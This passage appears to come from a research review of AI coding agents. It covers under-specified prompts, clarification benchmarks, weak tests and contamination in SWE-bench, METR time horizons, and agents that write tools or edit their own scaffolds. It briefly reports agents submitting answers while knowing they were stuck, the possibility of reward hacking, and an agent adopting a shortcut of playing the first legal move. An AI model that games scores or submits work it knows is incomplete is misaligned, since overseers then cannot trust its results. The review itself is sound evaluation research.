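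On 68 tasks of this kind, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 38 without hints, 37 with names alone and 50 with declarations. The gain from declarations is large, even though they leave the method to the agent. When the hints also included descriptions that another model had written from the solution, Luna solved only 39. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a weaker model, rose from 7 tasks to 20 with declarations, and to 49 when descriptions were added. But it solved only 19 when similar descriptions came in a different layout, so the 49 is hard to interpret. Each figure comes from one run per task.

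Telling a current model what the tests require can therefore still improve its accuracy a lot. The evidence that telling it which method to use also helps is much weaker than PartialOrderEval's scores suggest.

### When an omission does little harm

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) slightly degraded the original prompts. For each problem, GPT-5-mini wrote one version with a single requirement removed, one with vaguer wording and names, and one with typos and formatting errors. Ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to Claude Sonnet 4, attempted HumanEval and 1,055 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

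A fix is a case where a model failed with the original prompt but passed with the damaged one, and a breakage is the reverse.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval: change in pass@1 | HumanEval: fixes per breakage | LiveCodeBench: change in pass@1 | LiveCodeBench: fixes per breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 points | 0.20 | −0.9 points | 0.89 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | 0.40 | −0.2 points | 0.99 |

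The average ratio of 0.89 on LiveCodeBench understates the harm of removing a requirement, because one of the ten models had a ratio of 2.00 and pulled the average up. Together, the models had 294 fixes and 387 breakages, a ratio of 0.76. GPT-5-mini, which scored highest with the original prompts, lost 4.0 points. The harm was still far smaller than on HumanEval.

Akli and colleagues attribute most of this difference to redundancy. A HumanEval prompt is a signature with a description that averages 231 characters. A LiveCodeBench prompt has a longer description, a list of limits, input and output formats, and worked examples, so the same requirement often appears in more than one form. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The damaged prompt omits the requirement that the integers be distinct and positive,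 but it keeps an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18, from 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. If repeats were allowed, five ones would total only 5, so the example rules out repeats.

A second explanation is that some details mislead the model. In another problem, roads of different lengths connect a set of cities, and the program must find the length of the shortest journey that visits all of them. A round trip would use every road twice. The traveller need not return, so the best journey covers the longest path between any two cities only once, and the answer is twice the total road length minus that path. In the example, the roads total 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. Given the original prompt, a model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. After Akli and colleagues deleted the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹, the model subtracted the longest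 path and passed. They think the limit, together with a warning in the example about very large numbers, had led it to a wrong shortcut.

This is plausible for the road problem, but their counts don't show that misleading details are common. Their totals imply that typos and formatting errors, which remove no requirements, led to 296 fixes and 338 breakages on LiveCodeBench. Removing a requirement led to about as many fixes. Almost any edit seems to fix the code for some borderline problems and break it for others.

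Akli and colleagues also point out that 69 problems improved in at least two models when the wording was made vaguer, and 27 did when a requirement was removed. But if the improvements had been distributed randomly across problems, the expected numbers would have been about 58 and 32. Redundancy is the better-supported explanation for why omissions did so little harm.

### Missing requirements in existing codebases

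An issue in a real project may lack the information altogether. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed one to three kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, from issue descriptions in SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open model, resolved 23.7% of 700 shortened issues, compared with 43.8% when it had the full descriptions. The drop is much larger than on LiveCodeBench, probably because the edits removed each chosen kind of information wherever it appeared, leaving little redundancy.

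An agent could limit the harm by noticing what the request leaves out. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tests this with pairs of real code changes, in which the first change introduced a defect and a later one fixed it. The agent is given the first task and has to foresee the unstated edge case that the original programmers missed. According to the paper's full title, agents don't catch their own bugs.

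The agent may also be able to ask for missing details. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them involving existing codebases and half involving database queries. The gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. In one task, the code had to warn users about an outdated feature, but the instructions omitted the version number to put in the warning. Agents had a tool for asking a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing fact only if the question concerned one of the gaps.

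With all the information supplied, four models solved between 67% and 85% of the codebase tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for it, they solved between 1% and 9%. They found only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the information.

The scoring exaggerates the collapse in performance. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, and counted a task as solved only if the agent resolved all of them. An agent with an independent 35% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only about 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps found is the more useful measure, but it is still low.

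The GPT models rarely asked for clarification and went straight to writing code. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Many gaps in the requests became visible only after the models started work. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

### How much asking recovers

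More recent models do much better when instructed to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request. It can ask a simulated client, who has the complete requirements, any number of questions, but it must finish asking before it writes any code. The task counts as solved if the finished software passes all the acceptance tests.

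| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Among nine models, GPT-6 Astra did best after asking, at 67%, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 (63%) could be chance because there were only 100 tasks.

Scores without questions are so low partly because the tests depend on details that nobody could infer, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. The instructions specifically required agents to ask about these details. A separate agent running the same model also checked the simulated client's answers for accuracy and completeness, so a human client might answer less reliably.

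Agents lost some of the information they received. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent about the requirements in a separate run, so that the questions could not help it write the code. Agents gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the agent described the requirement correctly but its code failed the matching test.

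The contrast between HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar suggests that deciding to ask is harder than asking useful questions, but the two also differ in other ways. SWE-Clar tested newer models, told them to ask and let them do so before they had committed to a design. *CONTRA* (2026) also reports that methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the same request and asks about points on which they behave differently. It misses fewer necessary questions but asks many unnecessary ones.

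Training can improve both a model's decision about whether to ask and the questions it asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a small reward for each question about missing information and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on codebase tasks, and vice versa. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for a separate coding agent. With its help, the agent solved 36.8% of shortened issues, about the same as with GPT-5's questions. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

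An agent that modifies itself without supervision has no client to ask for more detail. It may learn how its scaffold works now by reading its own code and running tests, but not necessarily what its developers would want from a new version.

### Which details help most

Zi and colleagues labelled what each summary contained to find out which details were useful. Longer summaries more often specified the inputs and outputs, covered edge cases and broke the solution into steps. Accuracy rose over the same range of lengths, so these details could plausibly have helped. But they all became more common together, and Zi and colleagues did not remove them one at a time, so the study does not separate their effects.

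In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) tested three models on versions of 65 real bug reports with different details removed, with three attempts at each version. Removing suggested fixes multiplied the odds of success by 0.65. Removing both suggested fixes and clues about the bug's location multiplied the odds by 0.42, which would lower a 50% chance of success to about 30%. Removing the expected behaviour and the steps for reproducing the bug had no statistically significant effect.

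Those results suggest that information about how to do the job helps more than information about what the result should be. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a similar order in their shortened issues, where error messages had the strongest association with success, followed by guidance on implementation and then expected behaviour, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Both studies concern bugs in existing code, where an agent can often work out the intended behaviour from the code around the fault. A suggested fix can also contain most of the answer, as in PartialOrderEval.

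An agent writing new software has less information to work from, so specifying formats matters more. A program that writes dates as day/month/year will fail a test that expects year-month-day, however good its code is. The gain from declarations on SWE-bench Pro is the clearest evidence that such details help a recent model. Luna solved 12 more tasks when given names with files and inputs, but names alone did not help.

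The best evidence on edge cases comes from *Specification Before Generation* (2026). It placed the same 267-word specification before each of 50 tasks involving money, time, repeated requests and access rights, where an overlooked case can do damage. Five leading models all produced fewer of the defects that the study had listed in advance, and the weakest models improved most. The specification could not have contained the solutions, because it was the same for every task. The study counted only particular defects, so it does not establish how many more programs were correct overall.

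Step-by-step instructions probably matter less as models improve, because a strong model can often work out the steps itself, though it can't reliably guess an arbitrary format that the request doesn't specify.

Adding text does not in itself reliably improve results. Bruno and colleagues found that success rates were lower for longer bug reports, even after controlling for the difficulty of the bug and the size of the fix. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compared 360 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and found that more specific standing instructions did not consistently improve the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from the project notes that developers write for agents. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents mostly had the information they needed. One agent correctly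 identified from the code which inputs a newer version of a program had to reject, but it connected the check for the older version incorrectly.

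## What passing tests show, and how errors add up over long tasks

Tests check a program's results on a limited set of inputs against what the tests' author expected, so a patch (a set of edits to existing code) can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. The model may also have seen the fix during training, or the project's maintainers may not want the code. Researchers have studied these problems most closely on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

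### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-bench Verified task changes how Django, a Python web framework, gives a database password to another program. The password goes into an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the correct patch converts it to text first. The benchmark's test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that passed without the conversion but would fail with a password stored as a number.

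Yu and colleagues searched the whole benchmark for gaps like this. They used GPT-5 to write tests for relevant lines of code that earlier tests had never run. GPT-5 then wrote patches that were wrong but still passed, and more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

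A manual check found that the new tests for 53 tasks wrongly required details of the original fix, so Yu and colleagues corrected them. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Earlier estimates were mostly lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites 7.8% and 12.75% from two previous studies. *UTBoost* (2025) rejected 15.7% of 584 passing patches, but when Yu and colleagues applied its tests to their 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105, or about 1%. The estimate depends heavily on which patches researchers examine and how hard they look for errors.

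### Problems seen in training

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, so a model may have trained on both the problem and its solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this problem, called contamination, as one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping the benchmark. For each task, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash could write out the fix, including line numbers.

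Remembering a fix helps most when the tests require something that the task description omits. The tests for one Django task use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced it. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much contamination raises scores overall.

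OpenAI's other reason was that many tests reject correct solutions. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the older model o3 often failed, and judged that about 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Claude Mythos fails only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have inferred the missing details from each project's conventions or remembered them, and the score doesn't show which.

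OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its contamination was rarer and less severe. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. For 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. Yu and colleagues found a bigger problem when they searched for wrong patches in a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Stronger tests lowered scores on that sample by an average of 16.5 points.

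### Patches that maintainers would reject

Even a correct patch may not be good enough for the people who have to maintain the project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

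This estimate adjusts for how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would get 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

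Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable patches, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. More recent models still have trouble meeting this kind of standard. Fable 5.2, for example, scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

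For an agent that edits its own scaffold, the reasons patches are rejected matter more than the overall rejection rate. Untidy code may run well but make the next edit harder, while a patch that breaks other parts of the scaffold can do damage immediately.

### Fifty steps at 98% each

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

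Tests can recover much of this loss. Suppose they catch 90% of failures, and the agent can retry a step once with the same 98% chance of success. A step then succeeds either on the first attempt or after a caught failure and a successful retry:

0.98 + (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.99764

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.99764⁵⁰, or about 89%. This assumes that steps and retries are independent, that tests never reject a correct step, and that any uncaught error ruins the whole task.

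Unlimited retries would raise the figure only to 90%, because the tests never catch most of the remaining failures. If the tests caught every failure, a single retry would raise it to 98%.

A catch rate of 90% may be optimistic. Out of every 100 patches from the former top agent on SWE-bench Verified, about 21 failed the original tests and another 17 passed those but failed stronger tests. The original tests therefore caught about 21 of 38 wrong patches, or 56%. This estimate is rough because some of the 21 may have been correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. An agent on a new job may not have tests this good and may need to write its own. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a way to measure the quality of such tests by running them on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue.

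| Tests and retries | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No tests | 36% |
| Tests catch 56% of failures, one retry | 64% |
| Tests catch 90%, one retry | 89% |
| Tests catch 90%, unlimited retries | 90% |
| Tests catch every failure, one retry | 98% |

### Where real agents differ

Retries are less useful in practice because a model often fails at the same task repeatedly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest.

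The same can apply to the steps within a task. Suppose half of the 2% of failures come from steps the model can never do, and the other half come from bad luck. With a 90% catch rate and one retry, the chance of completing 50 steps falls from 89% to about 57%. A retry needs something new, such as an informative error message, a different method or another model.

Failures that cluster in particular tasks can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. If an agent never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and succeeds at 96% of steps on the others, its average success rate per step is 98%. Without any tests, it would complete 56% of its 50-step tasks, rather than the 36% given by the simple calculation.

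An error that isn't caught right away doesn't always make the task fail, either. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent may discover an earlier mistake when a later step behaves strangely, and go back to correct it. These differences can raise or lower the success rate, so the arithmetic can't replace measuring agents on long tasks.

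### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure of what models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and a model is usually several times faster on tasks it can do.

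To estimate these, METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks suspicious runs for reward hacking, meaning a raised score without the intended work. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

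Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is the time at which log₂(t) equals a/b. A larger b means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. If each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, these figures imply a factor of about 0.57. A nine-hour task, about four times the 50% horizon, would then have about a 24% chance of success.

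If GPT-5 had the same chance of a fatal error for each minute a task would take a human, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and it would complete only 6% of nine-hour tasks. Its measured results were worse on short tasks and better on long ones. One would expect this if tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for the model.

### The latest horizons

The longest horizons have grown from about two hours to about a working week in just over a year. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

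| Model | Date of measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The two Opus figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

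By the spring, METR was running out of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The newest measurements, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), use a new suite with much longer tasks. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled a little more than every six months, according to Cotra.

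The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in those estimates could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

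The shape of the curve is another source of error. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a horizon a long way within that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in that range, so it is especially uncertain.

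The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need no knowledge of an existing project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced team member would be faster on familiar code.

Models still do worse when success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This weakness matters for self-modification, which depends on good checks. On real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard expected of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

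### Why 80% matters more for unattended work

A 50% success rate can be very useful when someone checks the results. If reviewing a patch takes ten minutes and writing it would take a day, using the model still saves time even if half of its patches are thrown away. Without a reviewer, the failures go into use unless a test catches them.

Unattended tasks also tend to depend on each other. If an agent does five tasks in a row and each relies on the one before, a 50% success rate per task gives it a 3% chance of getting all five right. At 80% the chance is 33%, and at 99% it is 95%. The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide to unattended work than the 50% horizon, although 80% is still too low for code that every later run will use.

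METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. METR has found similar trends at both levels, so this is a reasonable guess, but the ratio could easily have changed since GPT-5.

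### Editing software the agent depends on

Because a scaffold edit affects every later run, uncaught faults in the scaffold can accumulate. Suppose an agent edits its scaffold before each of 50 tasks. Each edit has a 2% chance of introducing a fault, and tests catch 90% of faults, so about one edit in 500 introduces a fault that the tests miss. If these faults are never fixed, the scaffold has about a 10% chance of containing at least one by the last task. On average, about 5% of the tasks would run on a faulty scaffold, compared with 0.2% if each fault affected only one task. If the tests caught only 56% of faults, the chance of a faulty scaffold by the last task would be about 36%.

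Scaffold code is also prone to the kind of error that weak tests miss, because one part often relies on another. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar case in Django. A bug fix changed `escape`, a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, which required a matching change in the code that turns web addresses into links. A patch without the second change passed every test, because the tests checked only the output of `escape`.

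A fault can make later errors harder to catch. For example, an agent might edit its own code to save tokens by keeping only the first 2,000 characters of a command's output. Python normally prints the error message at the end, after a list of the calls that led to it. The edit passes tests with short outputs, but in later tasks the agent may no longer see why a program failed. Its retries would then be less useful, and it could mistake a failed run for a successful one.

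Small losses of reliability are harder to notice than outright faults. If an edit to an agent's scaffold lowers the success rate per step from 98% to 97%, the chance of completing 50 steps without tests falls from 36% to 22%. On a quick check of ten five-step tasks, the old scaffold would pass an average of 9.0 and the new one 8.6, a difference usually too small to distinguish from chance. A check therefore needs either many short tasks or some as long as the agent's real work.

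Keeping the previous version makes it easy to undo a bad edit once someone notices it, but undoing the edit doesn't correct the work the agent did in the meantime. If that work included further changes to the agent's tools or tests, someone has to check those too.

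## Tools and skills a model writes for its own later use

Saving a new tool is the mildest lasting change an agent can make to itself. The idea dates from 2023. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and searched them by description when it faced a new goal. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, a stronger model wrote a reusable function and a cheaper one called it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on libraries of such tools, 2 from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

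Many agents now store what they have learned as skills. A skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. The file begins with a name and a one-line description. The agent normally sees the descriptions first and opens the full instructions only if a skill looks relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million listings of public skills. About 60% of the skills that could be downloaded contained only the instruction file.

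### How a tool enters the library and leaves it again

The agent first has to notice that part of its work will be useful again. An agent that judges this badly fills its library with skills that fit only one task. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a score and feedback after each task and let them create or revise skills before the next one. Over 500 tasks, GPT-4o saved 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex saved 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often.

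The agent then writes the function or the instructions, and may generalise wrongly. One of GPT-4o's skills selects records by date, using the condition `start_date <= date < end_date`. This excludes the end date, which may have suited the trading tasks the skill was meant for. If an agent later used the skill to find sales from 1 to 31 March, the results would omit 31 March without any error. An agent could avoid this mistake by reading the skill's notes, which mention the exclusion.

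A model can also write a guess into a stored tool as fact, and later runs that use the tool then repeat it. In one SkillsBench task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. A skill that the model had written earlier stated as fact that the coordinates were in millimetres, and both runs that used its script got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The guess was reasonable, and the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept it.

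Testing a tool before saving it can catch some of these errors. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tools for playing games, and the scaffold checked that each new tool loaded and ran, but not that it improved play. Claude Opus 5 had become much better at Go, but in its last round of revision it made an error in a tool, and its score dropped sharply.

After writing a tool, the agent stores it with a description, and a later run has to find it. Li and colleagues examined Codex and Gemini CLI runs that had access to skills the same model had written. In 10 of 12 runs, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills.

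A library that a stored tool depends on may change before the agent runs the tool. Stored tools can also interfere with each other. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against capturing a certain pawn early in a chess game, but its program took a move from a stored list of opening moves before it reached those rules. Fifteen rounds after GPT-5.5 added the first rule, the program was still making the same losing capture.

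### Skills written by models and by people

SkillsBench has 87 automatically tested tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and software engineering. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write skills for each task, then attempt the task with only those skills.

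| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. But the experiment tested instructions written in advance, not learning from experience. The model could read the task and look around its environment, but it was told not to solve the task and received no feedback.

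It is also unclear why the scores fell so far. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents often ignored the skills, but that would not explain the drop, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none. Li and colleagues examined only a few runs, which they chose for their extreme results. *SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark.

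The benchmark also favours skills written by people. Li and colleagues chose these skills from the top quarter by quality, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Model-written skills did help in a related experiment. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made two to six versions of each of 20 tasks, most of them adapted from SkillsBench. Six models wrote skills from one version of each task, using four methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted every version. It succeeded 10% of the time without skills, 27% to 31% with model-written skills, depending on the method, and 74.5% with human-written ones. The model-written skills worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the version they were written from.

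The starting score is low partly because Zhong and colleagues selected tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill. Sonnet also used 60% to 84% of the model-written skills, which probably explains some of the difference from SkillsBench.

Nearly all the model-written skills were plain instructions. Even with the method that produced the most scripts, only about 1% of skills included one, compared with about a third of the human-written skills. Li and colleagues found that some of the most helpful human-written skills included a working script and sensible default settings, so models may be leaving out one of the most useful parts.

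Further optimisation can apparently close the gap with human-written skills. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench with automatically optimised skills, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with none. The method tailors its skills to particular tasks, so this is weak evidence of how well they would work on unfamiliar ones.

A skill library may also add little beyond a plain record of earlier work. ContinualSkillBench has 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Doing the tasks in sequence with a skill library raised the score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field. In six of these, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback but could not write skills. The average score was 0.469 when agents started each task afresh, 0.585 when they kept the record, and 0.582 when they kept the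 record and wrote skills.

Skills helped more when the answer had to match exactly, while the record alone usually did better on open-ended questions. Some of the gain on open-ended questions may come from learning what the grader scores highly. A skill library would probably matter more over thousands of tasks, when the full record no longer fits in the context window.

### Tools that improve between games

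The strongest results for self-written tools come from *Agent Plasticity*, where agents had many chances to revise their tools. In the main experiment, each agent played 16 training games per round against the chess program Stockfish, which Singh and colleagues had limited to various strengths. Running at full skill, Stockfish also rated each of the agent's moves. The same model that played then had up to 50 calls to study the games and revise its stored programs and notes, while its weights stayed fixed.

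Before the first revision and after each of the 20 rounds, fresh runs of the agent played 12 games against opponents of similar strength and 12 against a stronger one. The agent never saw these games when revising its tools. Singh and colleagues ran similar experiments with Go on a 5×5 board and Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides, on a 6×6 board.

The table gives held-out scores against opponents of similar strength, where a win counts as 100% and a draw as 50%. The final chess scores and Opus 4.8's final Go score cover the last five or six rounds.

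| Game | Model | Before any revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Chess | GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0% | 36.9% |
| Go | Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Go | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 10–25% |
| Hex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 77.5% |

Each starting chess score comes from only 12 games, so it could easily be wrong by ten points or more, but the largest gains are too big to be due to chance. Several other models barely improved at chess, and a few got worse.

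Sol improved by switching from choosing each move itself to using a program. In its first revision it wrote a chess engine, which searches through possible moves and replies, and within three rounds it was using its stored tools for nearly every move. Fable also wrote an engine, then changed it after specific mistakes. For example, after failing to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine treated repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw.

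Some of the gain may come from having time to write a chess engine, rather than from experience. The models already knew a lot about the game, and Singh and colleagues did not test agents that could revise their tools without seeing results. Later revisions seem to have helped too, since Sol's held-out score peaked at round 12, long after it began relying on its engine.

"Held-out" here also means new games, not new kinds of task. Every chess game starts from the same position, so a memorised fix can help in a new game. After one bad queen move in a training game, Sol added that exact position to a list of moves to avoid. The position came up again in a held-out game two rounds later, and the engine chose a better move. When Singh and colleagues removed the entry, the engine repeated the original mistake.

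Models differed greatly in how often they used what they had stored. GPT-5.6 Luna used nothing from its library on about 98% of the chess moves where something was relevant, compared with between 2% and 6% for Fable, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol. Frequent use did not guarantee a high score, since Opus 4.8 still scored far below Fable. In Go, Opus 4.8's score fell even as the share of moves on which it used a stored tool without an identified mistake rose to 93%.

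Luna's notes were sometimes harmful. An agent lost the game if it ran out of model calls, so Luna wrote a note to play the first move in the list of legal moves. By round 20, it was doing this for 65% of its held-out moves. In one game, it gave away a knight and later allowed checkmate.

Singh and colleagues also measure how much an agent gains for the money spent on learning, which they call plasticity:

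plasticity = (score after learning − score before learning) / cost of learning

The cost covers the training games and all revisions, including rejected ones. Spending after the scores stop improving would lower the number of points gained per dollar, so the rate is calculated only up to the point where a smooth curve fitted to the scores has made 90% of its rise. Across the three board games, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233 and Fable gained 57, although Fable reached the highest scores. These rates depend on what each company charges for its model. The fitted curve also cannot fall, so it does not show declines like Opus 4.8's in Go.

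### Stronger opponents and a harder game

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Fable's score in Go rose from 0% to 50% against the stronger opponent, and from 20% to 80% against the usual ones. Hex was an exception. Sol improved from 28.1% to 78.1% against the stronger opponent, possibly because the games began with ten or eleven moves already played on a small board, so a search program could examine much of what remained.

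NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, was much harder to improve at. Of six models, only Claude Opus 5.5 made a clear gain over 40 rounds, from an average of about 2,000 points to about 6,000. Sol had the highest plasticity on the board games, but its NetHack score fell from about 570 to 420. A well-known kind of search program can play board games, but there is no equally simple method for NetHack, which hides much of the dungeon from the player.

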